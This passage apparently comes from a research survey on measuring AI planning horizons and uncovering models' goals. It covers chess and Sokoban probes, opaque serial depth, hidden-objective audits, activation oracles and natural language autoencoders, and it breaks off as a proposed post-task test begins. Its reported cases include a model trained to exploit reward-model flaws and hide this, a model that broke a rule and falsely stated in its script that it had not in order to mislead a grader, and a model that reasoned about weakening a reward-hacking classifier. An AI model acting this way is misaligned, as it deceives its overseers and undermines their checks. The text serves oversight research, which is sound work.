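| Task | Criterion | Estimated look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing ordinary text | Probe beats a baseline of word frequencies | Less than 8 tokens |
| Rhyming couplet | Probe reads the rhyme at the line break | About 8 tokens |
| Rhyming couplet | Replacement at the line break changes the rhyme | None at 8 tokens |
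| Counting digits (parity) | Probe reads the final answer | No counting steps |
| Common-sense questions | Probe often reads the final answer at the start | Several hundred tokens |
| Finding a path through a graph | Model gives the right first step without writing any reasoning | 5 steps |

The first three rows come from Ma and Rui, and the next two from Xu and colleagues' Tele-Lens probe. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found the same dependence on the task in other models when they compared grammar with path-finding.

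The last row comes from Xu, Jettkant and Ruis. They adapted Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task so that the model has to name only the first node on the branch that leads to the target. All the branches have the same length, so the model can't do better than chance unless it traces one of them from end to end in a single forward pass. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o solved the task on branches of up to five nodes.

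This test needs no probe, because a correct answer is itself evidence that the model worked out the steps it didn't write. It also shows why the unit matters, because the same look-ahead can be counted as one token, the single node the model writes, or as five steps.

Converting the figures to time makes them even harder to compare. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes eight tokens in 0.16 seconds. But if an agent's next step is to start a program that runs overnight, looking one step ahead to the result means looking hours ahead. Researchers should therefore report the task, criterion and unit with each estimate.

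### Checking the methods on a chess network

Whether a method has recovered a language model's plan correctly is hard to check, because nobody knows in advance what the plan was. Plans are easier to check in games, where the rules determine where each move leads and researchers can compare a plan read from activations with the best line of play or with the moves the player goes on to make.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search, leaving only the network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. The network chooses a move in one forward pass, so any look-ahead must happen inside it.

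"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" counts each player's turn as one move. The first move is the one the chess network Leela is about to play, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's next turn. Its dataset contains about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not, since these were more likely to require look-ahead. A probe identified the destination square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

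For the causal test, they altered each board slightly, in ways that affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then inserted the activation from one square of the altered board while Leela was processing the original. Doing this at the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 at the most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle.

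Jenner and colleagues also found a single attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking only that link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. So the procedure detects look-ahead to the third move, and the information travels in the direction we would expect if Leela uses a later move to choose an earlier one. However, the 92% applies only to difficult puzzles that have one best line and that Leela had solved, and it would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

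Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and at the seventh move it was only slightly higher than for probes on a random network. Replacing activations at the seventh move's square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead and that the seventh is near its limit. By the more usual way of counting, the seventh move comes six turns after the first, and only three of those six turns are Leela's.

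The effect at the fifth move depended strongly on the puzzle's pattern. It was largest when the opponent twice in a row captured on the square Leela had just moved to, and Leela then played the fifth move to a different square. It nearly vanished when the fifth move went to the square the opponent had just reached. A single horizon for Leela would hide this variation. It would also depend on the smallest effect that counts, because with thousands of puzzles even a negligible effect can be detectably larger than a control's. Reports should give the size of the effect at each distance as well as the largest distance at which it exceeds the control's.

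Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela was divided between two lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other. This is evidence that the network weighs alternatives, which the rhyme experiments did not establish for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Checking the methods on Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes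 did far better than ones that saw only the board. The comparison favours the agent somewhat, because a linear probe could hardly solve a Sokoban puzzle from the board alone.

The predictions across the grid formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five turns before moving, which gave it more time to compute. The same agent can therefore appear to plan better or worse depending on when someone measures it.

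Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the network's third layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels. As a control, they used random vectors from untrained probes, which did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

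These interventions redirected whole routes, but they don't measure how far ahead the model plans. Bush and colleagues repeated the change on the short route at every turn, so we can't tell from their results how many moves a single early change would have affected.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues measured how far ahead a similar agent plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found parts of the network, called path channels, that each hold a map of where the agent or a box will move in one direction. Short-term channels predicted moves well for about the next ten steps, and long-term channels predicted them from there to the end of the game. The agent uses the long-term channels when, for example, two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

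To test whether these stored moves mattered, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels had carried over from the previous turn and let the network recompute it from the current board. The rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels cut it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The agent evidently relies on stored plans. But this test does not separate near moves from distant ones, and the team's more precise interventions aimed only to change the agent's next action, so the evidence that its plans reach beyond ten steps comes mainly from prediction.

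The methods thus recover plans that match the play in both chess and Sokoban, including some much longer than a line of verse. They may work less well on language models. In these games, each future move corresponds to a square on the board, so researchers knew where to look for it, but the parts of a plan for an essay or a program don't correspond to known locations in this way.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

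If the controls are sound, a result of eight tokens means the model plans at least eight tokens ahead on that task. It may plan further, because a plan can take a form that nobody probed for or exist in more than one place. The 63% may also understate how much Gemma 3 27B uses rhyme information, since the model can apparently also get the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders could help find plans that nobody thought to probe for.

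A model can also look ahead correctly and then not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela had the right move in an intermediate layer but played a different one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Later layers had overridden the right move, usually in favour of a safer-looking one. The future moves were still readable, and intervening on them still changed the probability of the correct first move. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

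A test based only on Leela's chosen move would have found no planning in these puzzles, which Jenner and colleagues had excluded. Similarly, a language model may represent a distant word but then write something else because another tendency is stronger. Researchers can detect such cases by measuring changes in the target word's probability instead of only counting the outputs in which it appears.

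The task may keep a model from planning as far ahead as it can. Taufeeque and colleagues studied an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards. They made the connections that extend its plans 1.4 times as strong, which let it solve a 40-by-40 board. Measurements on the original boards would have missed this ability.

The way a model is trained can also hide how far ahead it could learn to plan. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis found that language models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight nodes did no better than guessing, while models trained on branches of five could solve some problems with branches of eight. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. The "ceiling" in their title is a limit on what a model discovers when it trains on a single depth and gets credit only for the final answer,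 not on what it could learn to do.

### Written reasoning, notes and tools

A written plan lets a system pursue a long-term goal without looking far ahead at any one moment. An agent could follow one for three weeks while moving a company's records to a new database, and an experimenter who examined its activations might find that it never looked beyond the current command.

Writing out the steps makes a large difference even on a small problem. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis let models write the path from the target back to the start, the models solved graphs with 20 steps, the most tested, after only 20 training updates. Each written step needed only one connection. Models could presumably solve problems with many more steps by writing a longer chain.

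An agent with memory isn't limited by the length of a single conversation. It can summarise its work when it runs out of space, leave notes for its next session or send instructions to other agents. Tools can also do some of the looking ahead. For example, a program can search thousands of possible schedules and return the best one to a model that considered none of them.

Look-ahead distance is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead a whole system plans, but it still matters for oversight. If the model looks only a few steps ahead in its activations, a longer plan has to pass through its notes or its reasoning, where people can read it. Oversight also requires that people understand what they read, which the procedure does not test.

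### What an upper bound would require

Probes that fail to find a longer plan can't rule one out, however many are run, so an upper bound has to come from a limit on what the model could compute. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one such limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a system can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next, not counting operations that run in parallel with that chain.

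They allow each operation to combine at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore has a depth of two, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. They apply the same counting to every layer of a model. For Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where T is the number of tokens. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, because attention can combine information from many positions in parallel.

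Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a broader set of basic operations. For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they estimate

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers, so this formula gives it a depth of about 5,300, less than half the other figure. Comparing models' depths makes sense only under the same definition, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a known model's.

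They also count text as readable only if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material, and nobody has added new kinds of output or trained the model to treat the text as a code for its activations. Under these rules, written reasoning, summaries and messages between agents add no opaque depth. Memories stored as vectors add opaque depth because they let one forward pass continue another's calculation without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider depth unbounded in a system with an unrestricted memory of this kind. A model that reasons by feeding its activations back into itself multiplies its depth by the number of rounds, so a thousand rounds in Gemma 3 27B would allow more than 11 million successive operations.

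These figures are limits on computation, not on how far into the future a model can plan, because a model may need no more operations to represent next year than to represent tomorrow. No one knows how many operations a step of planning takes, so 11,662 can't be converted into a number of tokens or moves. Theory gives only a general reason to expect a limit. If widely held conjectures are true, there are planning problems that circuits of very low depth can't solve, however many operations they perform in parallel.

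The measure's usefulness also depends on the written reasoning remaining informative. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure so that developers could calculate it before training, so it doesn't change if later training makes the reasoning unintelligible. A model could then carry a long plan through text that nobody understands while its calculated depth stayed low.

A narrower upper bound is more realistic. Developers might show that a model can't solve path-finding problems beyond a certain depth without writing out its reasoning, even after extensive training on easier versions. They would also have to rule out vector memories and test whether people can follow the written reasoning. This would bound unwritten planning on one kind of problem, but not how distant an outcome the system could act for, since a single simple action can influence an event years away.

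### How the strongest models compare

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the rhyme and grammar experiments. Path-finding tests allow a rough comparison with newer models because they don't require access to activations. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Given a few worked examples, it reached seven steps. This is probably an underestimate, because they couldn't fine-tune it, and fine-tuning always did at least as well as worked examples in the other models.

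A transformer with 1.6 million parameters reached three steps on the same task, and fine-tuned GPT-4o reached five. On this task, unwritten planning has therefore grown much more slowly than model size. This is a reason to doubt that the newest models can plan hundreds of unwritten steps ahead, but path-finding may not be typical, because a model that has learned common patterns in code or business could skip many steps that it would have to work through in an unfamiliar graph. Sheffield and colleagues also cite *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the length of task that frontier models can complete without a chain of thought. This measures ability, and a model could do well by recalling solutions instead of planning them.

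Architecture may matter more than size. Sheffield and colleagues found that opaque depth has grown slowly in open models, none of which exceeds 17,000 on their measure. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose system card appeared in September 2026, they rely on public statements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has put the depth of its computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous models. They also report that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', for reasons that remain unclear.

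Some reports suggest that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. If so, results from Gemma or Qwen may not carry over directly. A layer in a looped model has a different activation on each pass, so a plan could be readable on the third pass but not on the first. Researchers would have to search every pass as well as every layer and position. Only OpenAI, or someone with its permission to access the model's activations, could do that.

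## Finding the goal a model is pursuing

Two models could both plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit" while pursuing different goals. One might choose the word only to complete the rhyme, and the other because it has learned that its grader likes animals. Both would be planning equally far ahead, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to find out why each model chose the word. Most work on this question uses systems whose goal the researchers already know, either because someone trained the goal into the system or because the system is moving towards a visible target.

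### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers who train chatbots by reinforcement learning often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. Reward models have flaws that a chatbot can learn to exploit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting such flaws and trained it to hide that objective.

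Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained in two stages. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

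Lindsey and colleagues report that during this second stage, the model also became more likely to act on the preferences left out of training and on new ones that appeared only in its prompt. For example, it began to follow a poem with a verse about the poem itself, though nobody had trained it to. The model seems to have learned a general strategy of producing whatever reward models rate highly, since a set of 47 separate habits would not explain this behavior.

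Marks and colleagues then asked teams that did not know the objective to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later study of auditing methods. Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access to the training data from differences in skill.

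In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an AI agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools played the same game many times and found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. The agent may do worse in other audits, because the researchers had also used this game while developing it.

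The interpretability tool in that study was a sparse autoencoder. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded when its training data included the fake documents and failed when it did not. The tool may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. They repeated the audit with natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, and trained these on generic text only. The table shows the results of all these audits:

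| Auditor | Access to training data | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Human team | No | 0 of 1 |
| AI agent, single run | Yes | 13% |
| AI agents, many runs pooled | Yes | 42% |
| Newer AI agent with other tools | No | Under 3% |
| Newer AI agent with a natural language autoencoder | No | 12–15% |

The last two figures come from Anthropic's summary of the work. The two sets of AI audits used different agents, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

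The improvement from under 3% to at least 12% has two possible weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the autoencoder from copies of the model under audit, so its own weights contained the fake Oxford paper. It could have mentioned reward models because of what it had learned rather than what the activation contained. Giving it activations from the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would test this. The graders also counted an audit as successful if it showed that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, but this knowledge doesn't by itself show what drives the model's behaviour.

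### The objective in the model's circuits

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the objective with attribution graphs, the method they had used on the rhyming couplet. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on pretraining text that included the fake documents but no conversations. One feature represented the reward-model biases. In pretraining text, it was active almost only in passages about the invented study or the biases.

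The feature was active almost everywhere in conversations. The researchers presented 100 short questions and statements as user messages to an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without the conversational format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the texts without the format.

The researchers then suppressed these features and measured how often the model still wrote what it expected a reward model to like:

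| User's request | Addition to the answer | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | A verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| A list of top law schools | A reminder to call 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| A list of top law schools | A reminder to vote | 56% | 0% |

The verse and the 911 reminder were among the behaviours left out of training. One small group of features therefore contributes to several unrelated behaviours, as expected if those behaviours all serve the same objective.

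The result was different when a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The model answered "Chocolate", which its training had directly rewarded. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, while features for herbs and other ingredients promoted it more strongly without involving the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model had learned a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate alongside its general strategy. Pushing the bias features below zero still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the answer depended on both sets of features.

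Suppressing the features gives better evidence of an objective than the 100 conversations do, but the features may hold the model's knowledge of what reward models score highly rather than the objective. Suppressing them could then remove information the model needs to pursue its objective while leaving the objective intact.

### Moving the target in a maze

In a maze, the goal is a place, so researchers can change it and watch where the system goes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that another team had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

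The model's choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on the maze's layout. In mazes where the two routes diverged, the researchers predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been correct 71.4% of the time.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

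They then edited the target by hand, setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value. The network often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the chosen square:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of taking the correct ith step of a path with n steps. The measure averaged 0.647 over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes when they edited one channel, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

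This is good evidence that the network uses the edited location as a target. The same kind of edit led it left in one maze and right in another, depending on the walls, which a simple push towards one move could not do. But the network did not always head for the edited location, just as it did not always head for the real cheese. Reading the cheese's location from the channels is therefore not enough to tell whether the network is heading there or to the corner.

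### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for a similar map in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a marked square one move at a time. A probe with a hidden layer, applied to activations recorded before the model reasoned, identified what was in each square with about 70% to 75% accuracy, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps marked several squares around the target as the goal, but the probe's top prediction was less than two steps from the target on average, even on the largest grids (15 by 15).

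The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map, and 82.5% matched. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. They conclude that the agent often fails because its map is inaccurate, not because it isn't pursuing the goal. The 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline, though, because two of the four moves can be equally good on an open grid, so even a random mistake would often be correct on a slightly inaccurate map.

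A second probe was used to predict the agent's upcoming moves. After the agent had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time. Before the agent had reasoned, it got all five of the next moves right 7% of the time, versus 0.1% for random guessing. Routes often run straight for several squares, though, so a predictor that repeated one direction would also beat random guessing.

The agent's behaviour was also less tied to the stated goal than these probes suggest. When the researchers added a key that had no use, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A probe for the marked square would not have revealed the key's influence.

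The causal evidence is weak. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the conversation markers, where the map was readable, had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is much like giving the model a different grid.

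Even a perfect map would not show that the model was trying to reach the marked square, because the prompt states where that square is and a model that only had to describe the grid would need the same information. A useful control would be to give the model the same grid with a different task, such as counting the walls, and see whether the probe still finds the marked square.

### Asking about activations in ordinary language

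Probes are of little help when nobody knows what goal to look for. *LatentQA* introduced a more flexible approach, training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples, which included questions about instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after the activations.

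The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. It receives each activation v at a placeholder token, where the program adds v to the oracle's own activation h after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to hide information. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The researchers had trained the oracles only on the original models, before the hidden information was added, so the answers could not have come from the oracles' own weights.

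Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracles activations from prompts that contained only a name. The oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nobody had trained them to express uncertainty, so they guessed even when they had little evidence, and they were often wrong.

A question can also suggest a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about 10%. In one test, they asked an oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle produced a made-up, unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable.

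Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem because nobody asks them a question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. Another copy, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into an activation. Training makes the average reconstruction error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

These tools can produce descriptions of aims that a model's output doesn't mention. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, but Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The autoencoder's text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

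An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that such a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by falsifying one claim in each text. The original texts identified the right activation among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and the falsified ones 94.9%. Training that rewards only reconstruction would therefore do little to correct a text that named the wrong motive but was otherwise accurate.

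More training doesn't reliably solve this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that more training made the texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. They place more trust in claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true.

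Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims in the texts produced by an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B by briefly rewarding claims that a judge could verify. Rewarding such claims throughout training made the texts vague. The method works for statements about the text a model is reading because a judge can check them, but there is no similar way to check statements about the model's motives.

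Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the autoencoder's text could reveal why a model gave an answer. They gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's text whether the mark had influenced the model. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the autoencoder raised the judge's accuracy above its early level. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which an auditor needs to know to identify the model's goal.

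In a broader test of auditing, tools that prompted the model worked better than tools that read its activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit to them. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour about 37% of the time, given up to ten guesses. The best tools, which generated many varied prompts and collected the model's responses, raised this above 50%. Activation oracles were the best of the tools that read activations. They helped greatly with some behaviours, but their answers were often too general or noisy to guide the auditor.

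### Representing a goal and pursuing it

A goal that can be read from a model's activations may not be the model's own. A model continuing a story about a burglar has to represent what the burglar wants, and an assistant has to represent what its user wants. The bias feature that Lindsey and colleagues found was active both when the model was reading about reward-model biases and when it was acting on them, so its activity alone could not distinguish the two cases.

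Conversely, a probe for the objective could find nothing even if training had selected the model's behaviour to serve that objective. Much of the chocolate habit, for example, served the objective without depending on the model's representation of it.

To show that a represented goal drives a model, a researcher could replace it with another goal and see whether the model's actions change to suit the new one. Suppressing the goal is a weaker test because many kinds of damage can stop a behaviour. Let a(s, g) be the best action in situation s for goal g. After changing g to g′, the researcher would look only at the set D of situations in which the two goals call for different actions, and calculate

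$$S = \frac{\text{number of situations in } D \text{ where the model takes } a(s, g')}{\text{number of situations in } D}$$

The edit should score well above random edits of the same strength. The situations should also differ enough that no single action suits the new goal in all of them. The maze experiment comes close to this, because the path to an edited target depends on the walls.

The same test can help show whose goal it is. If the goal is the burglar's, editing it should change what the model says the burglar does next, but not the model's own choices as an agent. It is harder to tell the model's goal from a user's, because a helpful assistant should also act differently when it represents its user as wanting something else. The researcher would therefore need situations where the user's wishes conflict with the suspected goal. For example, someone who asks for a list of law schools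 has no apparent wish for a reminder to call 911.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such a conflict by asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number when the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd one. They took the autoencoder's text at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Adding this vector only at that token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did.

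This suggests that the model was responding to what it took the reward to be, because the edit concerned reward and penalty, not a particular number. But the model also gives odd numbers when it has no formula, so the vector may only have erased the information about reward. An edit that changed the rewarded answers from even numbers to multiples of seven would be more informative, because a model that had lost the information would be unlikely to favour multiples of seven. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

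The hidden-objective model would be a good subject for a full version of the test. A researcher could edit the model's representation of reward models so that they seemed to dislike what they had liked, then check whether its recipes, poems and legal answers all changed to match. If they did, this would be much stronger evidence of a single objective than suppression provides. The model might still have the objective even if its outputs didn't all change, because it could store the objective in several places, as the maze network does, and the edit might reach only some of them.

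## Testing whether a model acts for outcomes after its task

Researchers can learn what a model is trying to achieve by editing a goal inside it and seeing whether its actions change to match. To measure its goal horizon, they also have to establish whether any of the outcomes it acts for come after its task ends. No published study appears to have run a full test of this, with a probe, an intervention and a check on the quality of the work. The test described below is therefore a proposal, although other researchers have tried several of its parts.

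### Post-task outcomes and beyond-episode goals

A model acts for a post-task outcome, meaning one that comes after it has handed over its work, if different beliefs about what follows the handover would lead it to act differently before the handover:

$$P(a \mid c, y) \neq P(a \mid c, y')$$

Here a is an action, c is what the model believes its options will do up to the handover, and y and y′ are two different beliefs about what those options will do afterwards. Suppose a model repairing a program can choose between two equally good patches. If it picks whichever one will make the company keep using the model next month, it is acting for a post-task outcome.

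*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 post, describes a model that may have acted for an outcome after its task. Researchers asked the model to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. The model reasoned about how to subtly weaken the classifier. Nobody was going to apply the classifier to the model's current work, so the sabotage could benefit the model only later. The post calls this weak evidence, because the researchers had built the model specifically to exploit its rewards.

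*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the related idea of a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal that concerns outcomes after the episode ends. An episode here is the period over which training directly pushes a model to optimize the consequences of its actions. If training lasts from January to July, no episode can be longer than six months, because no update to the model can depend on anything that happens later. The model could still learn a longer-term goal, because pursuing "get gold coins" may earn it as much reward in training as pursuing "get gold coins in the next ten minutes". Training could also favour a distant goal because such a goal gives the model a reason to perform well now in order to gain power later.

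A training episode can continue after a task ends. Suppose each repair to a program is a separate task, but developers reward a coding agent for the state of the program after ten repairs. An agent that makes the first repair with the tenth in mind is acting for an outcome after its task but within the episode, and its training explains this behaviour. An agent that acts for outcomes beyond the episode is more worrying, because it has learned something that its training did not directly reward. The test below detects both behaviours, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know how the model was trained.

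### Time preferences in activations

The closest work on activations concerns preferences between sooner and later rewards. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) gave Qwen3-32B pairs of answers, such as one about the next 30 days and one about the next ten years. They subtracted the average activation for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. The resulting direction distinguished short-term from long-term answers in new pairs with 96% accuracy, or 77% when the answers contained no explicit time words.

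They then steered the model along this direction while it advised a user whether to take some money now or a larger sum later. Without steering, the later sum had to be about 2.7 times as large, on average, before the model recommended waiting. Strong steering towards the short term raised this to 8.3 times, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1 times. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects and did not consistently raise or lower the ratio.

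Mráz and Shenk warn that the direction may also represent urgency or abstraction, because long-term answers tend to be more strategic. Their questions are also about the user's money, so the experiment measures the advice a model gives rather than its own goal horizon. A model can advise someone to wait ten years for a payment even if none of its own goals extend that far.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) found that a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, represents time horizons but doesn't use them reliably. A probe distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy. But when the researchers set a deadline of one to five years and offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, about half the time the model chose the larger sum, which would arrive after the deadline. Its choice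 depended mainly on the order of the options. Steering worked best four to seven layers below the layer where the probe was most accurate, so probe accuracy may not identify the best layer to steer.

Nobody seems to have verified by inspection that a model is myopic, meaning that it pursues only near-term outcomes. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that even a myopic model could deceive its developers in some circumstances.

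### Why finding the future in activations is not enough

Many tasks require a model to represent what happens after it has finished. To write maintainable code, it has to consider what another programmer may need to change next year. To draft a will, it has to consider what happens after the client dies, which may be decades later. A probe should find representations of later events in both cases, even if the model is acting only to do the task well.

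A backup is a harder case. Suppose a company asks a model to back up its records, and the backup succeeds only if someone can restore it next month. The model might test the backup on an empty machine before handing it over, but that test would not reveal that the files are set to expire in two weeks. To do the job properly, the model has to act for the sake of next month's restoration, which is a post-task outcome by the definition above.

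A rule against acting for any outcome after the task would therefore prohibit making good backups. A more useful rule would allow the model to act for later outcomes by which the user will judge the work, and prohibit acting for any others. The model could make sure that the backup can be restored next month, but it could not choose a file format so that the company will have to hire the same model to read it. Testers would have to list the permitted outcomes before running the test, since otherwise they could explain away almost any result as part of the job.

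### The matched-prompt test

The following design tests for an outcome that the user has not asked for:

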